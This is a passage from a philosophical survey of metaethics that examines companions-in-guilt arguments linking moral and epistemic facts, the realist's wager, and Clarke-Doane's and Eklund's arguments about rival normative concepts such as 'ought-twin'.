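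A survey cannot establish whether any positive normative claim is true (question 2) without a further premise linking what people believe to what is true. The studies described here did not address authority (question 6), but researchers could. They could ask whether Hume's Knave has a reason to stop stealing even if honesty would serve none of his ends, and separately whether stealing is wrong for him. They could also ask about the man with the pill. The studies compared morality with science, convention and taste, but not with prudence, so a participant who thinks that morality is a cultural invention may still believe that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

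## Whether one can be a realist about some oughts and not others

Joyce is an error theorist only about morality. Like him, many people who doubt that there are moral facts would still accept that there are reasons for belief and reasons to look after themselves. But Mackie's main objection to moral facts concerned their authority, and other kinds of reasons may have that authority too.

### Cuneo's argument

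Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that anyone who gives up moral facts must also give up epistemic facts, such as the fact that a certain belief is justified or irrational. In slightly different words, his core argument is this:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
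5. So moral realism is true.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends moral facts by pointing out that more respectable facts have the same supposed faults. Cuneo considers six: moral facts supervene on other facts, are supposed to motivate people, bind people regardless of what they want, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, explain little, and are the subject of persistent disagreement. He argues that epistemic facts are no better. His case is most convincing on the third, authority. As Cosker-Rowland points out in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, dinosaur bones are a reason for everyone to believe that there were dinosaurs, including people who would rather not.

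Cuneo's case is weaker on disagreement, since people argue far more about abortion than about what fingerprints show. He replies that ethics and epistemology are so closely connected that disagreement in one leads to disagreement in the other, as in disputes over whether religious belief is credible. That may be right about religion, but it doesn't show that people disagree about evidence in general as much as about morality.

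Even if steps 1 to 3 succeed, they refute only people who deny that there are moral facts. Street thinks that people's values make some moral claims true, so she can accept step 3 and still reject step 4. The argument is mainly a problem for error theorists like Joyce, who want to keep reasons for belief while giving up morality.

### Whether reasons for belief are just evidence

One can resist step 1 by saying that epistemic facts are natural facts about evidence. Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, defends this view even though he is a robust realist about morality and would have liked Cuneo's argument to work. He suggests that a claim's being reasonable for someone to believe is the same thing as its being likely given her evidence.

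Heathwood tests this with Moore's open question. Suppose a hedonist meets someone who denies that malicious pleasure is good in itself. The hedonist will think this person is mistaken, but won't think he has misunderstood the word "good". Now suppose Sally sees wet streets. She agrees that, given what she knows, it very probably rained, but she says it wouldn't be reasonable for her to believe that it rained. Heathwood thinks she sounds confused, like someone who says that a man with a niece but no nephew isn't an uncle.

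Cosker-Rowland objects to a related analysis, on which a reason to believe something is a fact that makes it more probable. If a healthy person is in her office today, it is slightly more probable that she will die there today, but her being there hardly seems to be a reason to believe that she will. Heathwood replies that it is a reason, though a tiny one, since it would be even more irrational to believe this of someone who wasn't going to the office. Requiring high probability instead causes other problems. If a man takes his wife's birth control pills, it is highly probable that he isn't pregnant, but his taking the pills is no reason to believe it.

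Heathwood thinks we could repair the formula and the repaired version would pass Moore's test too. But people who defend rival formulas seem to understand one another, just as the hedonist and his opponent do. Sally may sound confused only because every plausible formula gives the same verdict about her. So the test doesn't show that "reasonable" *means* anything about probability. Being reasonable and being probable could still be one property, as water and H2O are one substance, but a moral naturalist can say the same about goodness.

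Another question is what counts as a person's evidence. Suppose you walk into a room and seem to see a table, but a placard you didn't notice says it is only a realistic mural. Your belief that there is a table is still reasonable. Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou, who defend the analogy with morality in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, suggest that the analysis should therefore count only the evidence you *ought* to take into account, which would put an ought back into the analysis. Heathwood seems right to answer that an unread placard isn't part of your evidence.

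A harder problem is what makes evidence support one prediction over another. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. We take this as evidence that emeralds first examined in 2060 will be green, but someone who reasoned with "grue" would expect them to be blue. If our evidence supports our prediction only because we *ought* to reason with "green", then reducing reasons to evidence hasn't removed the ought. Reductionists need to find a natural fact that makes "green" the right word to use, such as a real resemblance among green things, and explain why that fact bears on the future.

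### Cowie's dilemma

Christopher Cowie tries to show that Cuneo's argument fails whether or not reasons for belief reduce to evidence. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), he imagines a departure board that lists his train for 0825. The board is evidence that the train leaves then. If his reason to believe this is nothing more than the evidence, an error theorist can accept reasons for belief without accepting anything strange, and step 1 fails. If his reason is something more, she can accept the evidence and deny the rest. She already denies that torture is wrong, so she will have little trouble accepting this further denial, and Cuneo can't use step 2 against her.

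Campbell objects that it is absurd to say that you have evidence for something but no reason to believe it, much like saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." But Cuneo and Case, who also defend companions-in-guilt arguments, disagree. They hold in their review of Cowie's *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2020) that strong evidence for a trivial truth typically gives nobody a genuine reason to believe it, because believing it wouldn't contribute to anything valuable, such as understanding. If they are right, there can be evidence without a reason, and an error theorist can say that this is true of all evidence.

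Cowie's dilemma also creates a problem for error theorists, though. Joyce and Olson reject Finlay's theory that moral reasons are relative to ends because they think that moral claims imply more authority than that. In *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, Das (2017) argues that what they say about moral reasons applies equally to reasons for belief. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won’t Save the Moral Error Theorist*, generalizes this, arguing that error theorists can't reduce epistemic reasons while insisting that moral ones are irreducible. They have to explain why we can keep the phrase "reason to believe" after giving up its authority, as we kept the word "atom" after learning that atoms can be split, but can't do the same with "wrong". They could say that a traveller loses nothing by treating the departure board as mere evidence, whereas a demand that nobody need obey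 is hardly a moral demand. That is plausible, but a naturalist like Railton, who thinks that there can be morality without such authority, won't accept it.

### Whether anti-realism about all reasons undermines itself

An error theorist can also accept step 1 and reject step 2. Streumer does this, since his error theory covers judgements about which beliefs and inferences are justified. Cuneo and Case report that Jonas Olson also accepts the analogy but thinks there are suitable substitutes for epistemic facts. Critics conclude from the analogy, as Olson puts it in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), that if there are no irreducibly normative reasons, there are neither moral nor epistemic reasons. Olson can still say that a traveller who wants to catch her train has a reason, based on that desire, to believe what the evidence supports.

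Cuneo argues that people who deny all epistemic facts undermine their own position. They contradict themselves if they say there is a reason to believe their position, and if they say there isn't, nobody makes a mistake by rejecting it. He adds that if there were no epistemic facts, no belief could be justified and there could be no arguments for anything.

The error theorist replies that a theory can be true even if there is no reason to believe it. Cowie points out that she can also say there is evidence for it, provided evidence is not itself normative. She can show people that her conclusion follows from premises they accept, and those who want true beliefs will often come to agree without also needing an irreducible reason to do so. Parfit himself allowed that "some skeptical arguments might succeed even if they undermined themselves" (quoted in Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality*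 (2019)).

Cosker-Rowland argues that if there are no epistemic reasons, nobody knows anything, because knowledge requires justification for belief and justification requires a reason. But people surely know some things, such as that there is thought. This is a good argument that there are reasons for belief in some sense. An error theorist can reply that evidence is enough justification for knowledge, without any further, authoritative reason.

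So the force of the charge depends on whether evidence is natural. If we can't explain evidence without using an ought, as the example of "grue" suggests, then an error theorist about all oughts must also give up evidence. Her theory might still be true, but she couldn't say that anything supported it. *Can We Defend Normative Error Theory?* suggests that if Streumer is right that nobody can believe the theory, its defenders would escape a version of this charge due to Spencer Case. Strangely, they would escape it by not believing what they defend.

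In any case, the charge affects very few anti-realists. Street and Blackburn both accept that people have reasons to believe things, though they explain this differently, so neither has to say there is no reason to believe their own theory.

### Prudence without morality

Joyce also wants to keep prudential reasons. That is easy in the case of the gladiator Celadus, who presumably wants to live. The man with the pill is harder, because he doesn't care about next month's agony. If he has a reason to take the pill anyway, then some reasons have authority, and an error theorist can't object to morality on the ground that nothing could have authority.

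In their review, Cuneo and Case raise a similar problem for Cowie's later view, on which the norms of belief are like those of etiquette and we have reason to follow them only because it is in our interest. They ask whether a person's interests give her reasons regardless of what she wants. If so, prudence is as suspect as morality. If not, Cuneo and Case ask why we couldn't also keep moral reasons, as reasons that depend on wants. Cowie would have to answer that moral claims imply authority and prudential claims don't. But people who say that the man is making a mistake about the pill don't seem to take it back when they learn that he doesn't care.

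Reasons for belief also don't always follow a person's interests. Cosker-Rowland describes Ella, who wants only to be content and is so fragile that almost any bad news would destroy her contentment. She finds extremely good evidence that her father has cancer. It may be best for her not to believe that he does, but the evidence still seems to be some reason to believe it. An error theorist can agree that it is evidence and deny that Ella has any further reason to believe it, but that reply doesn't explain reasons for belief in terms of prudence.

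*Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* rejects three arguments for extending the error theory from morality to prudence, including one based on the claim that prudential reasons are irreducible. An error theorist could resist these arguments by identifying a person's good with some natural fact, such as how much he will suffer over his life. The pill would then be good for the man whatever he wants now. But he could accept this and still ask why he should care, as Hume's Knave asks about justice.

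Someone could instead be a robust realist about prudence alone. She would think that the man's own future agony gives him an authoritative reason and that nobody else's does. This is consistent, but she couldn't reject moral reasons on the grounds that they are strange or irreducible, because she already accepts reasons of that kind. She would have to argue that other people's agony is the wrong sort of consideration to give him a reason. That seems hard, since she thinks that agony he doesn't care about can count simply because it will be his. Still, she and Enoch would be disagreeing about what gives people reasons, not about what kinds of facts there could be.

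### Anti-realists who study what people should do

Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* applies these questions to the rationalist community, a largely online movement of people who try to improve their own reasoning. Many of its members call themselves anti-realists. Garfinkel takes this to mean that they think there is nothing people should do or believe, and finds it hard to reconcile with their claims that people ought to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that other methods are incorrect, not merely different. Some of them reject every "should" and then conclude that you should just do what you want. Garfinkel points out that rejecting every "should" supports this conclusion no more than it supports any other claim about what people should do.

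They also argue about which decision theory is correct. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box. It has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that usually find a million dollars. As Garfinkel observes, the two sides agree about how much money each kind of person tends to get. They seem to disagree only about what a person *should* do, and if there are no facts about that, they are debating a question that has no true answer.

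Some readers replied that many rationalists are anti-realists only about morality. This removes the contradiction, but people who take this position still have to answer Cuneo's argument. Garfinkel notes that almost all the standard objections to moral facts work just as well against normative facts in general.

Another reader replied that "You should use Bayes' rule" is shorthand for saying that the rule produces the most accurate beliefs, and assumes that the listener wants accurate beliefs. Similarly, a physicist who says two things happened at the same time isn't denying relativity, because we take her to mean the same time for someone on Earth.

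This reply works as long as people agree about what counts as success, but another of Garfinkel's examples shows that they may not. A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. On average the pleasure exactly cancels the torture, so the lollipop makes accepting slightly better than refusing. A theorist who maximises expected satisfaction will tell him to accept, while one who approves of avoiding risk will tell him to refuse because he is almost certain to get only the torture. They disagree even though both know all the odds. A subjectivist can say that the answer depends on how the man himself feels about risk, but then neither theorist has found a rule for everyone.

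An anti-realist can also study how well decision procedures perform without asking what anybody ought to do. Garfinkel accepts this, but points out that the result depends on what we compare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, so which procedure performs best depends on whether we imagine changing one person's procedure or both. Someone who thinks one of these comparisons is the *right* one is again making a normative claim.

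### Uncertainty about one's own values

Garfinkel also thinks that a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about normative facts, because she thinks there are none. Sepielli suggests that a non-cognitivist can be in a state similar to uncertainty. Instead of being very confident that someone's act was slightly wrong, she would be very strongly in favour of blaming him a little. Garfinkel replies that it isn't clear that strengths of feeling obey the laws of probability.

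A subjectivist can explain uncertainty about values more easily, because she can assign probabilities to what she would value after careful thought, which is a fact about her own psychology. If a thoughtful stranger disagrees with her about whether animals matter, she should wonder whether she is wrong only if the stranger resembles her enough for his conclusions to be evidence of what hers would be, whereas a realist should wonder whether the stranger has noticed something. The subjectivist's question may also have no answer, because the values she would end up with might depend on which arguments she heard first.

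The difference affects how people do moral philosophy. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao asks why philosophers prefer simple moral theories even when these conflict with some of our judgements. Suppose, to illustrate his answer with invented numbers, that we judge ten kinds of act to be wrong, including injuring people and breaking promises. If each kind could be right or wrong independently, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of verdicts, and only one matches our judgements. If a single feature determines every verdict, and there are twenty candidates for that feature, there are only twenty possible patterns. If one of these also matches our judgements, and all the patterns on each hypothesis are equally likely, our judgements are about fifty times more probable on the simple hypothesis. That could outweigh a few judgements that the simple theory gets wrong.

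Zhao argues that error theorists and quasi-realists can't use this reasoning, because it assumes that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, though these truths may depend on attitudes. Subjectivists can use it in principle, but someone trying to predict her own considered values has little reason to expect them all to come from a single feature.

### Which mixtures survive

| Accepts | Rejects | Consistent if |
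|---|---|---|
| Reasons for belief, as natural facts about evidence | Morality | We can describe evidence without using an ought |
| Irreducible moral facts | Irreducible epistemic facts | The same condition holds (this is Heathwood's view) |
| Rationality, as facts about what serves a person's ends | Morality | Rationality doesn't have to settle what her ends or her attitude to risk should be |
| Authoritative reasons for belief, or prudential ones | Morality | The objection to morality isn't that authority is impossible |

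Someone who holds the view in the last row needs an objection to morality in particular. She might argue, for example, that people who reflect carefully come to agree about what evidence shows but not about what they owe to one another. She can't consistently reject morality on the ground that nothing could bind people regardless of what they want, and also insist that everyone ought to follow the evidence regardless of what they want.

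Cuneo's argument therefore rules out a common way of defending mixed views, but not the views themselves. It also has little force against people who reject authority everywhere, as *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes.

### The realist's wager

Some people think that we should act as if realism were true even if it probably isn't. Suppose a woman thinks there is only a one per cent chance that there are irreducible reasons. She can stay at home to look after her sister, whom she loves, or work abroad, which she thinks she would have most irreducible reason to do if there were such reasons. According to this wager, she should go abroad, because if there are irreducible reasons, she will have done what matters, and if there aren't, nothing matters, so she will have lost nothing.

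Let *p* be the probability that there are irreducible reasons. Let *G* be how much better it is to go abroad if there are, and *L* how much better it is to stay if there aren't. On average, going abroad is better if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If nothing matters without irreducible reasons, *L* is zero, and going abroad is the better choice for any *p* above zero. But if her love for her sister makes it at all better to stay, *L* is more than zero. With *p* at one per cent, *G* would have to be more than 99 times as large as *L* for going abroad to be better, and it isn't clear that there is a common scale on which to compare them.

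The wager therefore needs the premise that only irreducible reasons matter. Street and Railton deny this, and Blackburn would too. Even Streumer's theory doesn't support the wager. It implies that she has no reason to stay, but she would still love her sister, and the theory gives her no reason to ignore that. The wager does work for someone who cares only about doing what she irreducibly ought to do, since she can get what she wants only if there are such oughts. But hardly anyone is like this. Most people, as Lenman says of Enoch, would still care about other things if they stopped believing in robust realism.

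A similar wager applies to belief. If there are no epistemic reasons, nobody makes a mistake by believing in realism, so believing in it may seem safe. But this assumes that a false belief is bad only if there is an irreducible reason to avoid it. Someone who simply wants to know whether there are irreducible reasons would lose something by believing in them if there were none.

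## Whether independent normative facts would settle what to do

The realist's wager depends on the assumption that if there are irreducible reasons, knowing them would settle for the woman whether to go abroad. Justin Clarke-Doane denies this. He thinks there may well be normative facts that don't depend on our attitudes, but that someone could know all of them and still wonder what to do. He developed his argument from a problem about knowledge that also gives realists a motive for giving up uniqueness.

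### Making the target bigger

Street asked how evolution could have led us to true beliefs about values that had no effect on our ancestors. Philosophers of mathematics have faced a similar question since Paul Benacerraf raised it in 1973. Numbers and sets don't cause anything, so why are mathematicians so often right about them? As Clarke-Doane explains in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Hartry Field turned this into a challenge to explain how our mathematical beliefs could be reliable. Field lets the realist assume that those beliefs are true, and even justified, but she still has to explain why it isn't a coincidence that they are true.

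We can give an explanation of this kind for perception. Evolution and the workings of the eye explain why people who seem to see a tree usually have a tree in front of them. This explanation wouldn't reassure anyone who thought we might be brains in vats, since the evidence for it comes from perception, but it makes our perceptual beliefs more secure. The third-factor reply to Street tries to do the same for beliefs about value, but creatures with quite different values could give the same reply.

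In geometry the challenge has an easy answer. Euclid assumed that if two lines on a plane lean towards each other, they eventually meet. In hyperbolic geometry, which is just as consistent, some lines that lean towards each other never meet. Pure mathematicians don't argue about which geometry is right, because Euclid's assumption is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. If they had started with the hyperbolic assumption, they would have had true beliefs about hyperbolic lines instead.

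Mathematical pluralists say the same about more basic parts of mathematics. According to the Axiom of Choice, roughly, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way of picking one member from each. A pluralist can say that sets satisfy this axiom and that there are also "shmets", which are like sets but don't satisfy it. JC Beall advised, "if you're having trouble hitting the target, then just make your target bigger". Pluralists must also assume that people who rejected the axiom would be using the word "set" to talk about shmets, because if they were still talking about sets, their beliefs would be false.

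Pluralism is a form of realism, since talking about the shmets did not bring them into existence. But it gives up uniqueness, so two mathematicians who argue about the axiom may both be right about different things, neither of which is privileged.

A normative pluralist would say that there are facts about what we ought to do and also about what we *ought-twin* to do, where ought-twin is a different but similar property. Street's insect-like creatures could then be as reliable about what they ought-twin to do as we are about what we ought to do, without either species needing luck. Clarke-Doane thinks that Boyd, Jackson and Scanlon are already committed to this sort of pluralism, whether or not they meant to be. Pluralism raises a much more serious problem here than in geometry, because a geometer can study both Euclidean and non-Euclidean lines, but someone who learns that she ought to do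 something and ought-twin not to do it can't act on both facts.

### The new open question

Clarke-Doane's New Open Question Argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that the only way to save five people is to kill one.

1. We ought to kill the one. (This is only a supposition, and the argument works equally well if we ought not to.)
2. There is also a property of being what we ought-twin to do, and we ought-twin *not* to kill the one.
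3. Someone could know both of these facts.
4. She could know both and still be wondering whether to kill the one.
5. So knowing both facts doesn't settle what to do.

Clarke-Doane goes further than Moore, because the person in his example knows the normative facts as well. He quotes Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

More normative knowledge doesn't seem to help her. She may know that she ought to be guided by what she ought to do, but it is equally true that she ought-twin to be guided by what she ought-twin to do. Finding out which property the English word "ought" stands for wouldn't help either. An all-knowing linguist could tell her that, but she would still have to decide whether to kill someone.

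So far the argument concerns a person who knows both that we ought to kill the one and that we ought-twin not to. To show that knowing only the first fact doesn't settle what to do either, Clarke-Doane uses weakening, the logical principle that a valid argument stays valid when we add premises. If knowing the first fact settled what to do, it would still do so after we learned the second. By step 5 it doesn't, so knowing the first fact alone doesn't settle what to do, even for people who have never heard of ought-twin.

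This step works only if settling a question is like logical entailment, which new information can't undo, but new information often does reopen a settled question. A departure board can settle a traveller's question about when her train leaves, until she hears that the board is broken. Clarke-Doane could answer that the traveller then no longer knows when her train leaves, whereas the person in his example still knows what she ought to do. But then it is less clear why the fact about ought-twin should reopen that person's question about what to do. A realist can say that she already had her answer and has now learned something irrelevant.

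Ramon Das objects that Clarke-Doane contrasts ethics with mathematics unfairly, because pluralism about sets also leaves open the practical question of which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane replies that nobody expected mathematics to answer practical questions, whereas we ask what we ought to do because we have to decide how to act, not to collect "normative theorems". If the normative facts leave open what to do, they don't serve their main purpose. This reply seems right against a realist like Enoch, who defends normative facts by arguing that deliberation requires them. It may not trouble a realist who wants only to describe what is valuable.

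### Realism that is too cheap

In his 2026 comments on Williamson, Clarke-Doane accepts nearly everything Williamson says, including that realism needs little argument. He even grants that the act in question is rational, good and what we have most reason to do. But he objects that none of this is enough to decide how to act.

Clarke-Doane imagines someone who visits Moral Twin Earth and masters the local normative vocabulary, so she knows both what she ought to do and what she ought-twin to do. Which should guide her? If she follows the twin facts, she will do what she ought not to do, however much she knows. For practical purposes, he says, knowing only the twin facts would be as bad as having false beliefs about what we ought to do.

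He thinks this is a problem for any theory on which normative claims describe facts, not only for Williamson's. A constructivist who derives the facts from what every agent must value has to answer Enoch's shmagent, who asks why he should be an agent. Expressivists such as Gibbard avoid the problem because they think that deciding what one ought to do *is* deciding what to do, so they need no fact to connect the two.

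Eklund asks what it would mean for knowledge to "settle" what to do. If settling the question means being moved to act, many realists already agree that knowledge may not settle it, since they think a person can know what she ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. If it means reaching the last conclusion of her reasoning, that conclusion can be that she ought to kill the one. Clarke-Doane needs a third meaning. He says he is talking about deliberation, not motivation, and that settling what to do is an act that ends in an intention.

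This makes his conclusion easier to defend but less surprising, because we can see without ought-twin that knowing a fact differs from forming an intention. The argument is interesting only if it also shows that the facts give no *guidance*, so that the visitor could go either way without making a mistake. A realist will say that one of the choices would be a mistake, the ordinary one of not doing what you know you ought to do.

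Clarke-Doane also concludes that realism and objectivity are in tension. He argues that if practical questions were questions of fact, there might be enough facts to make several answers equally good, as there are in geometry. But he thinks practical questions are not questions of fact, and each of us can do only one thing, so these questions stay objective however many facts there are. Eklund objects that this shows only that each person must arrive at a single answer. Caligula can decide to torture someone while a guard decides to stop him, and each has done only one thing. People who hope that ethics is objective usually hope for one correct answer for both of them, and Clarke-Doane's conclusion falls well short of that.

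### Rival concepts

Eklund thinks there is a serious problem here but that Clarke-Doane hasn't described it properly. Suppose you *ought-plus* to do a thing if you ought to do it and it isn't helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists if ought does, and it closely resembles ought. But nobody who hears about it wonders whether to help people across the street on Thursdays. So a property can resemble ought without being a serious rival to it, and step 4 is plausible only for serious rivals.

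Eklund identifies these by what he calls their normative role, the part a word or concept plays in guiding action, for instance in deliberation and motivation. He imagines a community like the one on Moral Twin Earth, whose word "right" plays the same role as ours but stands for a different property. Its members are usually correct about which acts are "right" in their sense, but we find some of what they do abhorrent. If we tell one of them that his act was wrong and he answers that it was "right", both statements are true. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

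As Eklund explains in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), the story is compatible with realism as philosophers normally define it. There are independent facts both about what is right and about what is "right" in the other sense. He calls someone who is satisfied with this a mere realist. Many realists are what he calls ardent realists. They also think that reality itself favours some ways of acting, so that at least one of the two communities organises its life around the wrong thing.

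The ardent realist thinks there is a further question about which concept to live by, but she has trouble asking it. If she asks which concept is *right* to use, she is using our word, and the other community can reach the opposite answer with theirs. If she asks in purely descriptive terms, for example which concept is older or simpler, she is asking a different question. She could say that the question exists but nobody can express it, though Eklund finds that desperate.

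Clarke-Doane says that the further question is what to do. Eklund replies that unless "what to do" just means a decision, it could have a rival too, and someone could work out what to do and then wonder about what to do-twin. He suspects that there may be no further question, but he sees some merit in being an expressivist only about "what to do". That would explain why a question seems to remain even when someone knows all the normative facts. They still have to make a decision, which isn't the discovery of another fact.

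Golub argues that expressivism can give ardent realists what they want. If the other community's concept doesn't compete with ours, we can ignore it. If it does, which of us is right is an ordinary normative question, and we can argue, for example, that they are wrong about cruelty. Eklund asks what would make our claims true and theirs false. If the answer is that the world is that way, an ordinary realist could say the same. If the answer is minimalism about truth, a speaker who approves of an act will call it both right and "right", which shows that she approves of it but not that anything favours her over them. This seems a good reply to someone who wants the backing of reality. Blackburn, though, would probably say that it was never clear what such backing was, and that disapproving of the other community is all we need.

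### Whether reality privileges one ought

Realists can answer that ought, unlike ought-twin, is special. Green things resemble one another in a way that "grue" things don't, so someone who sorted emeralds by "grue" could say only true things and still miss how the world is divided up. Mark van Roojen, and Enoch and McPherson, have proposed that normative properties are among the most natural ones in this sense. If so, a community that organised its life around ought-twin would resemble one that did its science with "grue".

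Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If naturalness isn't normative, it has no bearing on what to do. He borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different properties. The first community's property is metaphysically more natural, perhaps because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that they have better taste in food. But if naturalness is normative, the argument starts again, because ought-twin will be natural-twin, and we have to decide which kind of naturalness to care about.

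McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018) may give the best answer to this. McPherson distinguishes authoritative norms from norms like those of chess, and he applies the same distinction to properties. A chess player can find that she ought to make a move according to the rules of good play and ought to avoid it according to the rules of etiquette. But McPherson thinks it makes no sense to suppose that two authoritative oughts conflict. An ardent realist needs to say only that some acts have a favourable authoritative property and no unfavourable one, and that no competing acts have a favourable one.

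Even if the other community says that its own property is authoritative-twin, an all-knowing being who understood both properties would see that only one of them really bears on how to live, since that is what "authoritative" means. Anyone who insists that the two are on a par is saying that neither is authoritative. In McPherson's view, the symmetry argument is then only a denial that there are authoritative properties, which realists were already familiar with. If someone asks why being authoritative matters, the realist can say that mattering consists in being authoritative.

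Eklund, in *Reply to Critics*, still thinks the prospects of breaking the symmetry this way are "pretty hopeless", for the same reason that the further question is hard to ask. Any normative word we use to describe the privilege belongs to one community or the other. McPherson's position seems stronger. We have to use some words to say what is special about ought, and what we say isn't false or empty just because other people could use similar-sounding words for something else. But his reply only describes what an authoritative property would be like, and gives no reason to think there is one.

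It also brings back the problem that pluralism solved. If only one of the many ought-like properties is authoritative, realists again have to explain how we, and not the insect-like creatures, came to be talking about the right one. Independence from our attitudes is compatible with there being one right property or many, but authority, at least as McPherson conceives of it, requires that there be only one.

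Some realists would rather deny that ought-twin exists. Williamson can't easily do so, since on his view there is a property for every predicate. Someone who thinks there are few properties could, but it would be odd to be so sparing with properties and still include normative ones. Clarke-Doane adds that even if ought had no rivals, we could ask whether to pay it any attention. If he is right, uniqueness doesn't guarantee authority either.

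### Whether deliberation fixes what "ought" refers to

Another way to avoid the symmetry is to deny that the other community is possible. The rules for "and" let you infer "P and Q" from P and Q, and either part from "P and Q". Any word that obeys these rules seems to have the same meaning. Perhaps "ought" is similar, and its role in deliberation determines which property it stands for. The imagined community would then be talking about the same property as we are, and since they apply the word to different acts, at least one of us would be making mistakes. Wedgwood, Gibbard and Enoch have all defended versions of this idea. The idea would also explain how we could disagree about ethics with intelligent spiders, if they had a word with the same role.

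Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that a word's role in deliberation is not enough to determine what it refers to. When we interpret someone's words, we try to make sense of her reasoning and to set a fair standard for when she speaks truly. John Dalton believed atoms were indivisible, but we can still say he was talking about atoms, because his experiments with oxides and other compounds connected the word with them. Democritus had a similar theory but no experiments, so there is nothing to show that he meant atoms rather than, say, molecules.

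Suppose some people invent a predicate, N, with a single rule: they may call an act N only if they respond to it with a certain pattern of deliberation, motivation, choice and feeling. The rule sets no condition on what the act itself is like, so a sadist could apply N only to cruel acts and still follow the rule perfectly. The Schroeters can't find any reason to hold him to one standard of correctness rather than another. They think an expressivist interpretation fits the rule much better. On that interpretation, calling an act N just expresses those responses to it.

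The Schroeters also describe a glutton who cares about nothing except pizza. The word "pizza" guides all his choices, but it doesn't stand for whatever ought to guide them. If he lost interest in food, he would still use it for flat bread with cheese and tomato. Opponents can reply that "right" is different, because someone whose priorities changed might start to call different acts right. The Schroeters accept that this difference is possible. The invented word N is meant to have only a normative role, so it is the best case for the proposal, but even N doesn't seem to stand for any particular property.

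One could make the role richer. Hare thought that moral judgements prescribe, that they apply to everyone alike and that they override other considerations, and he tried to derive a version of consequentialism from these features. But the richer the role, the easier it is to imagine a community whose concepts have a slightly different role, and the ardent realist then has to explain why ours are better. Eklund calls this problem the embarrassment of riches.

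McPherson thinks that the proposal wouldn't help ardent realists even if it were true. We could invent a connective that works like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its role would fix its meaning, but nobody thinks that reality favours using it. Eklund has a similar example in which a capricious god makes every word with the role of "right" apply to the same acts. Everybody would then be talking about one property, but there might be nothing good about the acts the god picked. Eklund replies that he claimed only that ruling out the other community was necessary, not that it was enough. The examples do show that we could all be talking about the same property without that property being worth following.

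### Whether knowing can be settling

Perhaps knowing what you ought to do, all things considered, is the same as settling what to do. If someone says she knows what she ought to do, all things considered, and asks whether to do it, she seems to be asking a question she has just answered. Scanlon made much the same point to Joyce about conclusive reasons.

Clarke-Doane asks whether "settling" names a factual relation. If it does, there is also another relation, settling-twin, and we can ask whether to settle our deliberation or settle-twin it. If it doesn't, and calling a question settled expresses a commitment, then the question was closed by a commitment rather than by knowledge. The appeal to settling-twin is unconvincing. Someone whose question is closed has nothing left to decide, whatever else is true of her, just as someone who has finished her dinner has nothing left to eat, even if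 there is another relation called finishing-twin.

A different example of Eklund's makes more trouble for this view. Suppose that Martians introduce the word "thgir" to stand for whatever property our word "right" stands for, but never use it in deciding how to live. A Martian could know that an act is thgir without having settled what to do. If the act's being thgir is the same fact as its being right, then knowing that fact doesn't settle what to do unless the person thinks of it in the way we do when we use "right". The realist can still reply that settling what to do takes both the fact and that way of thinking about it. But then the concept's role partly explains how the question is settled, and an expressivist would say that the role explains it entirely.

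Sarah McGrath raised two other objections in a symposium on Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics*, and Clarke-Doane (2024) answers them in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. In one, she argues that knowing what will happen plainly settles what to expect, so the idea of a fact that settles what to do is at least coherent. Clarke-Doane replies that what will happen doesn't entail what we ought to expect. He adds that even accepting the premises of a valid argument doesn't settle whether to infer the conclusion, since some logicians doubt basic rules such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q".

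In McGrath's example, someone who knows that it will rain isn't left wondering whether to expect rain. This is because she must already believe that it will rain in order to know it. But knowing that you ought to kill someone doesn't include killing him, or even intending to. So the example shows that knowledge can settle a question about what to believe, but leaves open whether it can settle a question about what to do.

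Her other objection is that ought may have no rivals. Some philosophers of mind think that nothing could be nearly the same as consciousness without being consciousness, and normative properties might be similar. Clarke-Doane replies that his argument doesn't need ought-twin. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him. You don't need to know that helping would be good, and Williams thought that a person who stopped to check would have "one thought too many". Clarke-Doane then imagines that helping *weren't* good, even if that is impossible, and advises helping the child anyway. If that advice makes sense, he argues, we can ask whether to consult normative facts at all.

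Parfit could agree about the child. On his view the child's danger is the reason, and a good person responds to the danger without first thinking of it as a reason. Likewise, a shopkeeper can give the right change without thinking about number theory, though a fact of arithmetic still makes it the right change. McGrath similarly suggests that deliberation goes from the underlying reasons to what to do, and that normative theories explain *why* the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane thinks this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. That seems too harsh, because no one learns from psychology that she chose wrongly. But if McGrath is right, realists should stop claiming that we need normative facts to make up our minds, and Enoch's argument from deliberation depends on that claim.

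### Whether there is one kind of authority

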